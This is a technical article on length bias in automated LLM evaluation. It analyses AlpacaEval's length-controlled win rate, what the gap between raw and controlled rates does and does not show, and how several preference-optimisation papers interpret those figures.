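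Fränken, Zelikman and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Supervised Alignment with Mutual Information Learning to Follow Principles without Preference Labels*, used this method to evaluate a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model that they had trained to follow written principles. They tested it on 250 requests for help and 250 harmful requests, grouped ties in length with the shorter responses, and averaged the win rates for shorter and longer responses. After three rounds of training, the model beat its original version 66 percent of the time on the requests for help and 77 percent on the harmful ones. The method needs no regression, and anyone can check it with a spreadsheet. Its weakness is that half the score can depend on very few prompts, for example when a model writes shorter responses than the baseline on only ten.

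The length-normalised win rate divides the raw win rate by a function of the average difference in length. Dubois and colleagues tried several functions, and a scaled logistic function worked best. They compared all the methods on the tests described above.

| Method | Rank correlation with Chatbot Arena | Spread across verbosity prompts | Points gained by truncation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw win rate | 0.94 | 26% | 0.0 |
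| Length-controlled | 0.98 | 10% | 8.5 |
| Length-normalised | 0.96 | 15% | 3.6 |
| Length-balanced | 0.95 | 15% | 40.8 |

Truncating responses inflates the length-balanced win rate, probably because a response cut to a few characters always falls in the shorter group, which leaves only a few excellent, intact responses in the longer group. Each group counts for half the score, so winning nearly all of the longer group adds more than 40 points.

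Length normalisation resists truncation better than the regression does and comes fairly close on the other two tests. The researchers preferred the regression because it estimates a defined quantity, the direct effect, and because its output behaves like a win rate, which normalised scores generally don't. The differences in correlation shouldn't count for much in this choice, because even the largest, between 0.94 and 0.98, was not statistically conclusive.

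### Later estimates of the correlation

All of these results date from 2024 and cover models of that time on one benchmark of fairly simple English instructions. The top of AlpacaEval's documentation still lists a correlation of 0.98 between the length-controlled rate and Chatbot Arena, but later estimates are lower. *Auto-Arena* (2024) put it at 0.82, though on only nine models, where a couple of swaps in the ranking can noticeably change the result.

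Liu, Liu and Cohan (2025), in *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges*, made a larger comparison using the April 2025 Arena ranking and 23 models, including Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Their main standard was the Arena's style-controlled ranking, and they repeated the calculation with the ordinary one. They also averaged each model's AlpacaEval rank with its rank on IFEval, a benchmark in which a program checks whether responses obey explicit instructions.

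| Ranking | Correlation with style-controlled Arena | Correlation with ordinary Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Raw win rate | 0.761 | 0.839 |
| Length-controlled win rate | 0.746 | 0.815 |
| IFEval alone | 0.919 | 0.893 |
| Raw win rate averaged with IFEval | 0.891 | 0.916 |
| Length-controlled win rate averaged with IFEval | 0.925 | 0.950 |

Both win rates agree with the Arena much less than they did in 2024. The length-controlled rate, which then agreed better than the raw rate, now agrees slightly less on either standard. With 23 models, a difference of 0.015 or 0.024 is too small to show that the correction does harm, but it doesn't support the claim that the correction helps. However, averaging IFEval with the raw win rate lowers its agreement with the style-controlled ranking, while averaging it with the length-controlled rate raises that agreement a little, so the correction may still contribute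 information that IFEval lacks.

Judged against the style-controlled Arena ranking, length control can correct the order of two models or reverse a correct order. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked 18th in the Arena and Llama 3 70B 65th, but Llama had the higher raw win rate, 36.0 to 32.0. Length control put Claude ahead, 46.5 to 38.1. Llama 3.1 405B ranked 22nd and the much smaller Gemma 2 9B 74th. Their raw win rates, 33.6 and 29.1, matched that order, but length control put Gemma ahead, 44.9 to 39.2.

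Liu and colleagues found that every benchmark they examined agreed less with the Arena than it had when it was released, with the largest drops for AlpacaEval and one other benchmark. They suggest that stronger models are harder to rank. The Arena's voters and prompts may also have changed, and the two studies used different sets of models, so the drop from 0.98 doesn't measure a decline in the method alone.

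Researchers who train models still rely on the length-controlled rate. *AERO* (2026) keeps it as the primary external evaluation of a training method, with Arena-Hard as a supplement. In *SP2DPO*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) use it as the main measure of quality and to choose the best setting for their DPO baseline. On a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model, their method raised the rate from 41.08 to 42.15 percent. The 23 models in the 2025 comparison had length-controlled rates between 20 and 57 percent, and even over that range the ranking matched human votes only loosely. Such a loose correlation across a wide range gives almost no information about whether people would notice a one-point difference between two versions of the same model.

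## What the difference between the two rates measures

The gap is the length-controlled win rate minus the raw win rate, in percentage points. It depends mainly on how the model's responses compare in length with the baseline's, and on how strongly the judge's preferences follow length. By itself, the gap doesn't show whether a model wins partly by being wordy, though papers on training methods often conclude that the model does if the gap is negative and doesn't if it is positive.

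### A formula for the gap

For a given prompt, let a be the sum of the regression terms that don't involve length, and let t be the scaled length difference, tanh(d / s). The predicted preference is logistic(a + φt) at the actual lengths and logistic(a) at equal lengths.

The average of the equal-length predictions is the controlled win rate. The average of the actual-length predictions is almost exactly the raw win rate, because when a logistic regression has a free constant (here the model term), its predictions have the same average as the data it was fitted to. Penalties on the coefficients change this only slightly. The controlled rate minus the raw rate is therefore close to the average of logistic(a) − logistic(a + φt) over the prompts.

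When the total changes a little, the probability changes by that amount times the slope of the logistic curve, which is p(1 − p) at probability p. Removing the length term changes the total by −φt, so

gap ≈ −100 × φ × average over x of [ tanh(d / s) × p(1 − p) ]

The approximation is rough when the length term is large. With a = −0.8 and φt = −0.5, the exact difference is 9.6 points, while the formula gives 8.4 if p is the probability at the actual lengths.

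When φ is positive, a model that usually writes less than the baseline has a positive gap, and one that usually writes more has a negative gap. The effect is scaled by p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at a preference of 50 percent, 0.09 at 10 percent and about 0.03 at 3 percent, so the same length term moves a score near 50 percent far more than a very low one. Quality enters the formula only through this factor, so it can change the gap's size but not its sign.

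Average length doesn't determine the gap either, because the regression divides each length difference by the standard deviation of that model's length differences, then applies tanh. A response 300 characters shorter than the baseline's has a scaled difference of −0.76 if the standard deviation is 300, but only −0.24 if it is 1,200.

### The gap on the March 2024 leaderboard

The leaderboard that Dubois and colleagues published shows each of these influences. In the table, "Best-of-16" means the system writes sixteen responses to a prompt and keeps one.

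| Model | Average length | Raw | Controlled | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (the baseline) | 2,049 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1,388 | 29.0 | 40.4 | +11.4 |
| Qwen1.5-72B-Chat | 1,549 | 26.5 | 36.6 | +10.1 |
| Samba-CoE-v0.2, best-of-16 | 1,578 | 27.0 | 31.5 | +4.5 |
| Snorkel-Mistral, best-of-16 | 2,616 | 34.9 | 30.0 | −4.9 |
| Falcon-7B-Instruct | 478 | 2.1 | 4.0 | +1.9 |
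| Guanaco-13B | 1,774 | 3.5 | 3.0 | −0.5 |

Claude 3 Opus wrote 661 characters less than the baseline on average and gained 11.4 points. Snorkel's model wrote 567 more and lost 4.9.

Qwen and Samba had nearly the same average length and raw rate, but Qwen's gap was more than twice as large, so average length and raw rate aren't enough to predict the gap. The two models' values of p(1 − p) must have been similar on average, so the difference probably comes from the length sensitivity or from how each model's lengths varied across prompts.

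Falcon wrote the shortest responses in the table, but length control raised its win rate by less than two points because its raw win rate was so low. Log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), remove this distortion because the regression adds its terms on that scale. In log-odds, length control raised Falcon by 0.66, from −3.84 to −3.18, and Claude 3 Opus by 0.51, from −0.90 to −0.39. The correction was larger for Falcon, although its gain in points was a sixth of Claude 3 Opus's.

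Guanaco-13B's responses were on average 275 characters shorter than the baseline's, yet its win rate fell by half a point under length control. Dubois and colleagues fit φ separately for each model, and this result would be unlikely if φ were a fixed trait of the judge. Guanaco's φ was most likely negative, meaning that the judge favored its responses less on the prompts where it wrote more, perhaps because it rambled. This is an inference, because the paper doesn't list the fitted values. The shorter average length could also come from a mixture of many slightly long responses and a few very short ones.

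Changes in rank are harder still to interpret. Guanaco-7B, with 2.9 percent on both measures, fell seven places because other models overtook it.

### An invented example

A toy case with invented numbers helps show how training can change the two rates. Suppose that φ is 1, every prompt has the same scaled length difference T, and difficulty has no effect. The raw rate is then logistic(model term + T), and the controlled rate is logistic(model term). The example takes φ as known because a real regression couldn't estimate it from data in which every prompt had the same length difference.

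| Version | Model term | T | Raw | Controlled | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −0.8 | −0.5 | 21.4 | 31.0 | +9.6 |
| Longer responses only | −0.8 | 0.3 | 37.8 | 31.0 | −6.8 |
| Better content only | −0.2 | −0.5 | 33.2 | 45.0 | +11.8 |
| Longer and better | −0.2 | 0.3 | 52.5 | 45.0 | −7.5 |
| Formatting trick only | −0.2 | −0.5 | 33.2 | 45.0 | +11.8 |

Lengthening the responses raises the raw rate by 16.4 points but does not change the controlled rate, so the correction handles this case well. Improving the content at the same length raises both rates, and making both changes together raises both substantially.

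The gap, though, is almost the same for the version that only became longer (−6.8) as for the one that became longer and better (−7.5). It also grows from 9.6 to 11.8 when the content improves but the lengths and the judge's sensitivity to them stay the same. In log-odds, the gap is 0.5 both before and after that improvement, but it produces a larger difference in win rate afterward because the win rate is closer to 50 percent, where p(1 − p) is larger.

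The last row is a model that has learned a layout the judge likes, such as bold headings, without improving the content or adding length. If the judge rewards this layout as much as better content, both rates are the same as those of the version with better content. No calculation with the two rates can distinguish the two versions, because the model term absorbs everything about the responses except length and prompt difficulty.

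Style control would remove the effect of headings that only please the judge from the corrected score, but it would also remove the effect of headings that help readers. LMSYS acknowledges that deciding which features count as confounders is partly a matter of interpretation.

### Reading a drop as reliance on length

According to *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency*, a model's drop under length control measures how much of its score depended on length. That is true only if the baseline's length is the right point of comparison, and often it isn't. Before training, the toy model wrote shorter responses than the baseline. If training had lengthened them just enough to match the baseline's, the model's raw rate would have risen from 21.4 to 31.0 percent through length alone, but there would be no drop under length control.

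Something close to this happened to Mixtral 8x7B in the test with verbose prompts. Its win rate in the verbose run was 1.4 points lower under length control. Someone who saw only that run might conclude that length had contributed little, but the raw rate had risen by 6.3 points with no gain at equal lengths. For GPT-4 Turbo, the drop was 12.7 points, close to the whole 14.3-point rise in its raw rate. The drop is a much better measure of length's contribution there because GPT-4 Turbo's ordinary responses are the baseline.

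Drops also can't be compared directly between models, because the factor p(1 − p) makes a point mean different things at different scores. A model at 35 percent and one at 5 percent can have identical length terms and very different drops.

Even if the drop from the raw to the length-controlled win rate accurately measured the effect of length, it wouldn't show how useful that length was to a user. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* divides the win rate into desirability, which covers correctness, toxicity and consistency and doesn't depend on length, and information mass, which is the amount of information in a response and does depend on length. On this account, some of the effect that length control removes comes from information.

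The choice of baseline can make it absurd to treat the drop from the raw to the controlled rate as a measure of dependence on length. *Enhancing Small LLM Alignment through Margin-Based Objective Modifications under Resource Constraints* (2025) compares small models with text-davinci-003. Its best training method has a raw rate of about 36 percent and a controlled rate of about 17, which would mean that more than half its score depended on length. Yet the paper credits this method with reducing length exploitation, because it raised the controlled rate above that of the starting model. Many other methods raised the raw rate but lowered the controlled one. The paper is right to compare each method with the starting model, since the large negative gap may reflect the baseline more than the method.

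The controlled rate contains no term for length, and in the toy case lengthening alone didn't lower it, so it is also a mistake to treat the correction as a penalty on long responses. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) reports that a model trained on preferences from GPT-4o scored poorly on AlpacaEval 2, and suggests that the length correction penalised its additional text. Its responses averaged about 200 characters more than those of a model whose training preferences came from a simple rule based on model size. If the regression is right, those extra characters can't explain a low controlled rate. Either the judge didn't often prefer the responses at equal lengths, or the regression attributed too much of their success to length.

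### Reading a positive gap as innocence

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) draw the opposite inference in *SimPO*, one of the best-known papers on preference optimisation. SimPO is a variant of DPO that scores a response during training by the average log-probability of its tokens, instead of comparing total log-probabilities with those of a reference model. The averaging is meant to stop the model from raising its score through length alone. Meng and colleagues concede that SimPO's responses on AlpacaEval 2 were up to 26 percent longer than DPO's. But SimPO's length-controlled win rate is consistently higher than its raw rate, which they consider a "stronger indicator", and they conclude that the method exploits length only minimally.

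The word "consistently" is not quite accurate. Mistral-7B-Instruct trained with SimPO had a controlled win rate of 32.1 percent, below its raw rate of 34.8 percent. Its responses averaged 2,193 characters, against the baseline's 2,049, so the formula predicts a negative gap for any positive φ, at least if the lengths are spread fairly evenly around their average.

There is less support for the premise that a positive gap indicates little exploitation. *SimPO* gives detailed results for four settings, each with a starting model and nine training methods, for 40 models in all. The controlled rate is higher than the raw rate for all 31 models whose responses average fewer than 1,930 characters, and equal or lower for the nine that average 1,977 or more. For these models, the sign of the gap therefore gives no information beyond what response length already provides. The gap is also positive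 for all four starting models, before any SimPO training that could exploit the judge or avoid doing so.

With Mistral-7B in the base setting, which starts from a model with only basic instruction training, SimPO doubled average response length from 914 characters to 1,868. The gap between the two win rates shrank from 2.2 points to 0.6 but stayed positive because the longer responses were still shorter than the baseline's, so SimPO passes the sign test.

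Chen, Ciobanu and colleagues (2026), in *AdaDPO*, use the size of the gap instead of its sign. Their method changes DPO so that training reinforces the preferred response as strongly as it suppresses the rejected one. It had a larger positive gap than DPO in 14 of the 16 combinations of training settings they tested. They interpret this as "reduced length exploitation".

That comparison is better than a sign test, since both methods started from the same Llama 3 model. But when a model writes less than the baseline, its gap also grows if φ rises. Doubling φ in the toy case before training would lower the raw rate to 14.2 percent and widen the gap from 9.6 to 16.8 points. A larger φ means that the judge's preferences follow length more closely, so a wider gap can reflect greater dependence on length. The gaps for the best run of each method were also only 2.2 and 1.9 points. Chen and colleagues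 have more direct evidence in the response lengths. Responses were shorter than DPO's in 12 of the 16 combinations, and the controlled rate was higher in 13.

Meng and colleagues also have better evidence than the sign of the gap, because they retrained the base Mistral model without SimPO's length averaging. Its responses grew from 1,868 to 2,345 characters and contained long repetitive passages. The raw rate fell from 20.8 to 13.2 and the controlled rate from 21.5 to 11.9. In this setting, the averaging did restrain length, and the judge preferred the result. With Mistral-7B-Instruct, removing the averaging also lowered both rates, but the responses became slightly shorter, so the averaging must have helped in some other way.

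### Changes between two versions of a model

The gap between one model's raw and controlled win rates reflects both the effect of training and the length of the baseline's responses. Comparing the model before and after training largely removes the baseline's influence, because the baseline is the same both times. The fall in the gap, which equals the raw gain minus the controlled gain, estimates how much of the raw gain came from response length.

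The strongest model in *SimPO* started as Google's Gemma-2-9B-it, which had a raw win rate of 38.1 percent, a controlled rate of 51.1 percent, and an average response length of 1,571 characters. After SimPO training, the rates were 65.9 and 72.4 percent, and the average length was 1,833 characters. The controlled rate was higher than the raw rate both before and after training, so the sign test detects nothing, but the gap between them halved from 13.0 points to 6.5. The raw rate gained 27.8 points and the controlled rate 21.3, so length control removes 6.5 points, or 23 percent, of the raw gain.

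The gap narrowed partly because of the scale. The new model wins far more often, so p(1 − p) is smaller for it, and the same difference in log-odds produces a smaller difference in win rate. In log-odds, the raw rate rose from −0.485 to 0.659, a gain of 1.144, and the controlled rate rose from 0.044 to 0.964, a gain of 0.920. The controlled gain is smaller by 0.224, or 20 percent of the raw gain. These figures are approximate because the log-odds of an average differ from the average of the log-odds.

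The two scales nearly agree for Gemma, but they can diverge when win rates are low. The table gives the same comparison for all five models that Meng and colleagues trained with SimPO from the starting points described above.

| Starting model | Average length | Raw | Controlled | Raw gain, log-odds | Controlled gain, log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base setting | 914 → 1,868 | 6.2 → 20.8 | 8.4 → 21.4 | 1.38 | 1.09 |
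| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 1,676 → 2,193 | 14.7 → 34.8 | 17.1 → 32.1 | 1.13 | 0.83 |
| Llama-3-8B, base setting | 1,082 → 1,795 | 4.6 → 20.3 | 6.2 → 22.0 | 1.66 | 1.45 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 1,920 → 1,825 | 25.3 → 40.5 | 26.0 → 44.7 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 1,571 → 1,833 | 38.1 → 65.9 | 51.1 → 72.4 | 1.14 | 0.92 |

For the base Mistral model, length control removes 11 percent of the raw gain if the gain is measured in percentage points, but 21 percent if it is measured in log-odds. The 21 percent figure is more plausible because the model's responses had doubled in length.

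After SimPO, the gap between raw and length-controlled win rates has opposite signs for Gemma and Mistral-7B-Instruct, so SimPO seems to exploit length on one model but not the other. But length control removes similar shares of their log-odds gains, 20 percent for Gemma and 27 percent for Mistral. Llama-3-8B-Instruct is the only model whose responses got shorter, and its length-controlled gain exceeds its raw gain. The claim of minimal length exploitation fits that model well and the other four less well.

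The comparison still can't show why the length term changed, because φ may differ between the two versions. Gemma's average shortfall in length against the baseline fell from 478 characters to 216, a drop of 55 percent, while its gap in log-odds fell 42 percent. That would be consistent with a roughly constant φ, but average lengths are too crude to establish it.

Nor does the remaining 80 percent of Gemma's gain have to be better content. Meng and colleagues print two responses to a question about how to tell whether someone is really interested in a conversation, both from Mistral models in the base setting. The DPO model gave a numbered list of six signs. The SimPO model sorted its signs under three headings, such as "Engagement", with bullet points below, and the researchers found this more readable. Many readers would probably agree, but the regression credits the model term whether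 the headings help a reader or only appeal to the judge. (The trained Gemma model also rose on Chatbot Arena, which is a separate kind of evidence.)

### Four patterns of change

Developers most often present a rise in both rates as proof of real improvement. Ayyagari makes a similar argument from a comparison of two different models. Qwen3-Next-80B beat the larger Qwen3-235B on the raw rate and on two length-controlled rates, with each of three judges. Because Next-80B also writes longer responses, he concludes that its win under length control rules out verbosity as the explanation. The win is evidence against length as the sole cause, provided the regressions estimated the effect of length correctly. But a win caused by the judges' preference for the model's layout or tone would also persist under length control. The result is at least stable, unlike the ranking of Llama 4 Maverick over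 Llama 3.3 70B, whose raw rates of 39.6 and 39.3 percent were so close that repeated runs or length control could easily reverse the order.

When the two rates favor different methods, researchers usually go by the controlled rate. In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025), the paper's own method has the best controlled rate, but a rival has a higher raw rate. The paper takes this as evidence of better alignment "not driven by verbosity". But the judge preferred the rival's responses as written. The paper's method comes out ahead only in a prediction about responses of equal length, which neither model wrote.

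The table shows a real example of each pattern. The Mixtral figures come from Dubois and colleagues, and the rest come from Meng and colleagues. The last two rows compare training methods applied to the same Llama 3 model. CPO and RRHF are two other forms of preference optimisation.

| Pattern | Example | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw up, controlled flat | Mixtral 8x7B, asked for more detail: raw 18.3 → 24.6, controlled 23.7 → 23.2 | The raw gain came through length | Whether the added text was useful to the user |
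| Both up | Gemma-2-9B-it, before and after SimPO: raw 38.1 → 65.9, controlled 51.1 → 72.4 | Length alone doesn't explain the gain, if the regression is right | Whether the rest is better content or something else the judge likes, such as layout or tone |
| Raw flat, controlled up | DPO compared with SimPO: raw 47.5 for both, controlled 48.2 → 53.7, length 2,000 → 1,777 | The judge likes the shorter responses as much as the longer ones | Whether the shorter responses omit something users need, and whether layout or tone made up for the lost length |
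| Raw down, controlled up | CPO compared with RRHF: raw 36.4 → 31.6, controlled 34.1 → 37.9, length 2,086 → 1,700 | The regression predicts that the judge would prefer the second model at equal lengths | Whether users would prefer its responses as written, which the judge liked less |

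## When the length correction misleads

Each prompt has only one response from the model, so the regression behind the length-controlled win rate uses the other prompts to estimate how the judge would have treated a longer or shorter response. That estimate can be wrong when nearly all of the model's responses are longer than the baseline's, or when the model writes its longest responses to the prompts it answers best.

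### Models that are almost always longer

If a model never writes a response as short as the baseline's, its score at equal length is an extrapolation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's responses are all between 1,200 and 2,800 characters longer than the baseline's, that these differences have a standard deviation of 400, and that the judge prefers the model's responses 60 percent of the time. Dividing by the standard deviation gives scaled differences between 3 and 7, and tanh turns all of these into values between 0.995 and 1. The length term is then practically constant, as the model term is. The verdicts determine the sum of the two terms, 0.405 (the log-odds of 60 percent), but not how much of it belongs to each.

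| Length sensitivity φ | Model term | Predicted at actual lengths | Predicted at equal lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.405 | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| 0.4 | 0.005 | 60.0% | 50.1% |
| 0.8 | −0.395 | 60.0% | 40.3% |
| 1.2 | −0.795 | 60.0% | 31.1% |

At the actual lengths, the four versions differ by less than 0.2 points on any prompt, so the verdicts can't distinguish them, yet their controlled rates range from 31 to 60 percent. Dubois and colleagues added a penalty on large values of φ because of the truncated responses. This penalty pulls the fit towards the first row, where the controlled rate still includes everything the model gained from its length.

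In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024), D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues suspected this problem in one of their own results. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on four sets of preference pairs with several methods, then tested the models on AlpacaEval 2 and MixEval-Hard. The questions in MixEval-Hard have known answers, and GPT-3.5 Turbo only checks whether a response agrees with them. The table shows changes from the starting model. "Imitation" means ordinary training on the preferred responses alone, and APO is the researchers' variant of DPO, which controls whether training makes each response more or less likely.

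| Training | Controlled rate | MixEval-Hard, June version | MixEval-Hard, August version | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of GPT-4 Turbo's responses | +6.99 | +2.45 | +5.05 | +1,883 |
| APO on GPT-4 Turbo's light revisions of the model's own responses | +5.08 | +7.65 | +5.95 | +520 |
| APO on pairs that prefer GPT-4 Turbo's responses | +1.87 | −6.50 | +1.65 | +10,001 |
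| Imitation of preferred responses from an existing dataset | −22.29 | −1.95 | +2.85 | +12,669 |

The model in the first row had the second-highest controlled gain in the study, but it gained much less than the model in the second row on the June version of MixEval-Hard. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues call the controlled gain disproportionately high and suggest a lack of overlap as a possible cause, since AlpacaEval doesn't check for overlap.

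They didn't examine the spread of lengths, so this remains a suspicion. Meng and colleagues found that the same starting model averaged about 1,900 characters in their tests, so the trained one probably averaged nearly twice the baseline's 2,049. But a minority of very long responses could produce that average while many others stayed short. Bias in the judge is another possible explanation. The model had learned to imitate GPT-4 Turbo, which was also the judge, and if GPT-4 Turbo favours its own style, it would favour such a model at any length. The two benchmarks also measure different things, so their results needn't agree.

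In the last two rows, both models wrote on average over 10,000 characters more than the starting model, yet one gained 1.9 points under length control and the other lost 22.3. Unless a few extremely long responses account for those averages, a developer can learn little from either figure about responses of 2,000 characters.

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suggest prompting a model for shorter or longer responses when the response lengths being compared don't overlap. This would supply the missing data, but an instruction to be brief also changes what the model includes, so the new responses would only show how the model performs under that instruction.

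### Length that carries content

Even with good overlap, φ can measure something other than the judge's preference for length. Suppose length has no effect on a judge's choices, and a model is strong on the topics in half of a benchmark's prompts. On those prompts, its answers are 1,000 characters longer than the baseline's and win 70 percent of the time. On the other half, its answers are the same length as the baseline's and win 40 percent of the time. The model's raw win rate is 55 percent, and a correct adjustment would leave it unchanged because length didn't affect the judgments.

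The regression has no measure of what the model knows, so when the model wins more often on prompts where it writes more, the regression attributes the difference to length. It estimates φ at about 1.3 and predicts that at equal lengths the model would win 40 percent of the time on every prompt. The correction has then removed 15 points of real quality, though the penalty on φ would reduce the error somewhat. The difficulty term helps only if the baseline is also unusually weak on the same prompts. The opposite error is also possible. If a model rambles when it doesn't know the answer, φ comes out too low and the correction removes too little.

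In that example, knowledge affects length and quality separately, and the longer responses could lose 1,000 characters without getting worse. But often the extra text contains the knowledge, and cutting it would make the response worse. Hu, Song and colleagues studied this case in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, where they treat response quality as the sum of desirability and information mass. They measure information mass with conditional entropy, which estimates how much information a text contains given the instruction. They assume the sum, but they tested each part by giving GPT-4 Turbo different instructions and comparing the results with its ordinary responses.

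Pasting the same response three times tripled its length but left its information mass unchanged, and its win rate fell below 50 percent. Responses full of broad, unrelated detail also lost. Asking for a thorough response raised both information mass and the win rate, while asking for a brief one lowered both. So this judge wasn't rewarding length itself, although on these prompts longer responses usually contained more information. By this measure, added length soon yields little extra information. Responses averaging 913 words had only about a quarter more information mass than those averaging 146.

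Hu and colleagues also had 25 tech industry workers with expertise in language models compare the responses. Besides the concise and detailed instructions, they tested a "Quality Enhancement" prompt, which asks for a detailed, relevant and logical response. With this prompt, GPT-4 Turbo beat its ordinary responses 70.2 percent of the time according to the judge and 66.7 percent according to the human evaluators. The length-controlled win rate was 49.4 percent, which would mean that the prompt only made the responses longer.

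Hu and colleagues cite the 17-point difference between the human win rate and the length-controlled rate as a flaw in the correction. Part of that difference is by design, because people compared the responses at their actual lengths, while the controlled rate predicts the result at equal lengths. The figures still bear on exploitation, because the judge's raw win rate was only 3.5 points above the human rate and length control removed 20.8. If the human votes reflect value to users, the correction removed far more than the judge's overestimate. But the votes may not reflect that value, since people can overvalue length too, as the lawyers in *JudgmentBench* probably did.

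### Comparing responses in the same length range

AdapAlpaca, the remedy in the same paper, changes the baseline instead of adjusting the verdicts. GPT-4 Turbo wrote five baseline responses to every prompt, one in each 200-word range up to 1,000 words. The judge then compares each response from the evaluated model with the baseline response in the same range. The table compares the resulting win rates with the raw and length-controlled rates for the same instructions.

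| Model and instruction | Raw | Controlled | Matched, by the judge | Matched, by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, concise | 16.0 | 35.2 | 28.4 | 29.6 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, detailed | 65.8 | 54.1 | 55.4 | 56.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, Quality Enhancement | 70.2 | 49.4 | 57.8 | 58.9 |
| Llama 3 70B, concise | 11.1 | 25.7 | 6.1 | 7.2 |
| Llama 3 70B, detailed | 50.8 | 38.6 | 43.0 | 42.0 |
| Llama 3 70B, Quality Enhancement | 56.5 | 42.6 | 50.9 | 51.6 |

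The judge and people agree to within about a point on the matched comparisons. The controlled rate is close to the matched rate for GPT-4 Turbo's detailed responses, about 8 points too low for both models under Quality Enhancement, and too high for concise responses. Qwen1.5-72B, the third model in the study, shows the same pattern with a smaller shortfall. A regression that attributes the effect of content to length would produce errors in these directions, because it would lower the win rate too much for long, informative responses and raise it too much for short responses with little content.

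Still, the matched rate is an imperfect standard for judging the controlled one. The matched rate compares responses at the length the model chose, while the controlled rate compares them at the length the baseline chose. The ranges used for matching are also so wide that a concise response of 30 words and a baseline response of 150 fall in the same one. This may be why GPT-4 Turbo's concise responses won only 28 percent of the time against its own short ones. A baseline response that has to fill 900 words may be padded, which makes it easier to beat. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that fitting a response to a set length can change its quality.

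Matching was used to check the effect of DPO on Tülu 2, a family of open models. For the 70-billion-parameter version, average response length rose from 184 to 267 words. The raw win rate rose from 7.3 to 15.7 percent, a gain of 8.4 points, while the matched win rate rose from 10.9 to 17.9 percent, a gain of 7 points. In log-odds, the matched gain is about a third smaller than the raw gain.

### One model with several controlled rates

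Dubois and colleagues found that telling a model to be concise or detailed still changed its length-controlled win rate. Researchers at Meta and New York University varied length more finely in *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024). They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to obey word limits, then gave it a limit for each AlpacaEval prompt, based on the shortest response from three strong models. They made the responses longer or shorter, without changing the model, by multiplying all the limits by the same factor.

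The trained model's length-controlled win rate ranged from 23 to 29 percent depending on the length limit in the prompt. With no limit it was 26.5 percent, compared with 22.9 for the original Llama, so changing the limit moved the score more than training had. A developer who tried several limits and published only the best result would gain about 2.5 points over the model's score with no limit.

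Hu and colleagues ran a more extreme version of this test in their AdapAlpaca experiments. They scored GPT-4 Turbo's responses in the five word ranges against its ordinary responses, which average 364 words.

| Words requested | Average words | Raw | Controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 200 | 146 | 20.7 | 43.8 |
| 200–400 | 355 | 47.3 | 47.4 |
| 400–600 | 541 | 62.6 | 51.0 |
| 600–800 | 708 | 71.2 | 54.3 |
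| 800–1,000 | 913 | 67.0 | 36.2 |

Length control shrinks the range across the first four rows from 50 points to about 10. As with the concise and verbose prompts, the remaining rise and the 6-point range for Llama could both reflect real differences in quality.

That explanation fits the last row less well, where the raw rate falls by 4 points and the controlled rate by 18. In log-odds, the correction grows from 0.73 at 708 words to 1.27 at 913. Tanh had probably levelled off already, so most of that growth must come from a larger φ, even though the model, the judge and the prompts were the same. Responses of 800 to 1,000 words rarely overlap in length with a baseline that averages 364, so φ is likely to be unstable. If this is an error, it lowers the score here, so missing overlap can make the controlled rate too low as well as too high.

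*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* argues that many prompts have no right length until someone supplies the context. "Give me information about Coco Gauff" could call for three sentences on a phone or several pages on a laptop. The paper therefore puts a word limit in the prompt. A response over the limit loses automatically, and the judge compares the others with a baseline that is always within the limit. This stops a model from winning by writing more and more, but the score now mixes quality with compliance. GPT-4 Turbo's April 2024 version broke 49 percent of the limits and won 29 percent of the comparisons, while Llama 3 70B broke 10 percent and won 38.5 percent. A judge that favors longer responses can also still reward a model for writing right up to the limit.

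### Judges with different tastes in length

In most of these results, the judge was a version of GPT-4, and newer judges may treat length differently. The filler test in *Judging the Judges* used 50 questions, each with a short response and a rewrite meant to add words but no facts. The score is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer response minus the share in which it chose the shorter one. For the second score in the table, the prompt asked the judge to reason step by step and rate each response on several criteria, and the judge evaluated every pair in both orders.

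| Judge | Plain prompt | Reasoning and criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.36 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.14 |

With the second prompt, all five judges leaned towards the longer response, so a preference for length depends on both the judge and its instructions. Claude's apparent dislike of padding amounts to six pairs out of 50, too few to establish that it dislikes padding. In 16 of the pairs, the rewritten version was shorter than the original, so the longer response wasn't the padded one. The judges also strongly preferred complete responses to truncated copies, but that could reflect a preference for either completeness or length.

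Other results from 2026 conflict. *Reliability without Validity* found almost no length bias, but *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (October 2026) found a bias towards verbose responses in all five of the 2026 language-model judges it tested, although their preference for whichever response comes first had almost disappeared. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) tested judges that handle images as well as text, and some strongly favoured a wordier response with the same meaning. These studies used different prompts and definitions of the bias, so their numbers aren't comparable, and a developer has to test their own judge with the instructions they give it.

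In principle the regression adapts to any judge, because φ is fitted to that judge's verdicts. Suppose padding doesn't affect the verdicts. If the model's answer lengths are also unrelated to how well it does, φ should be near zero and the correction should change almost nothing. But if the model writes longer answers on the topics it handles better, φ will be positive and the correction will remove only credit for quality, as in the invented case of the model that was competent on half of the topics.

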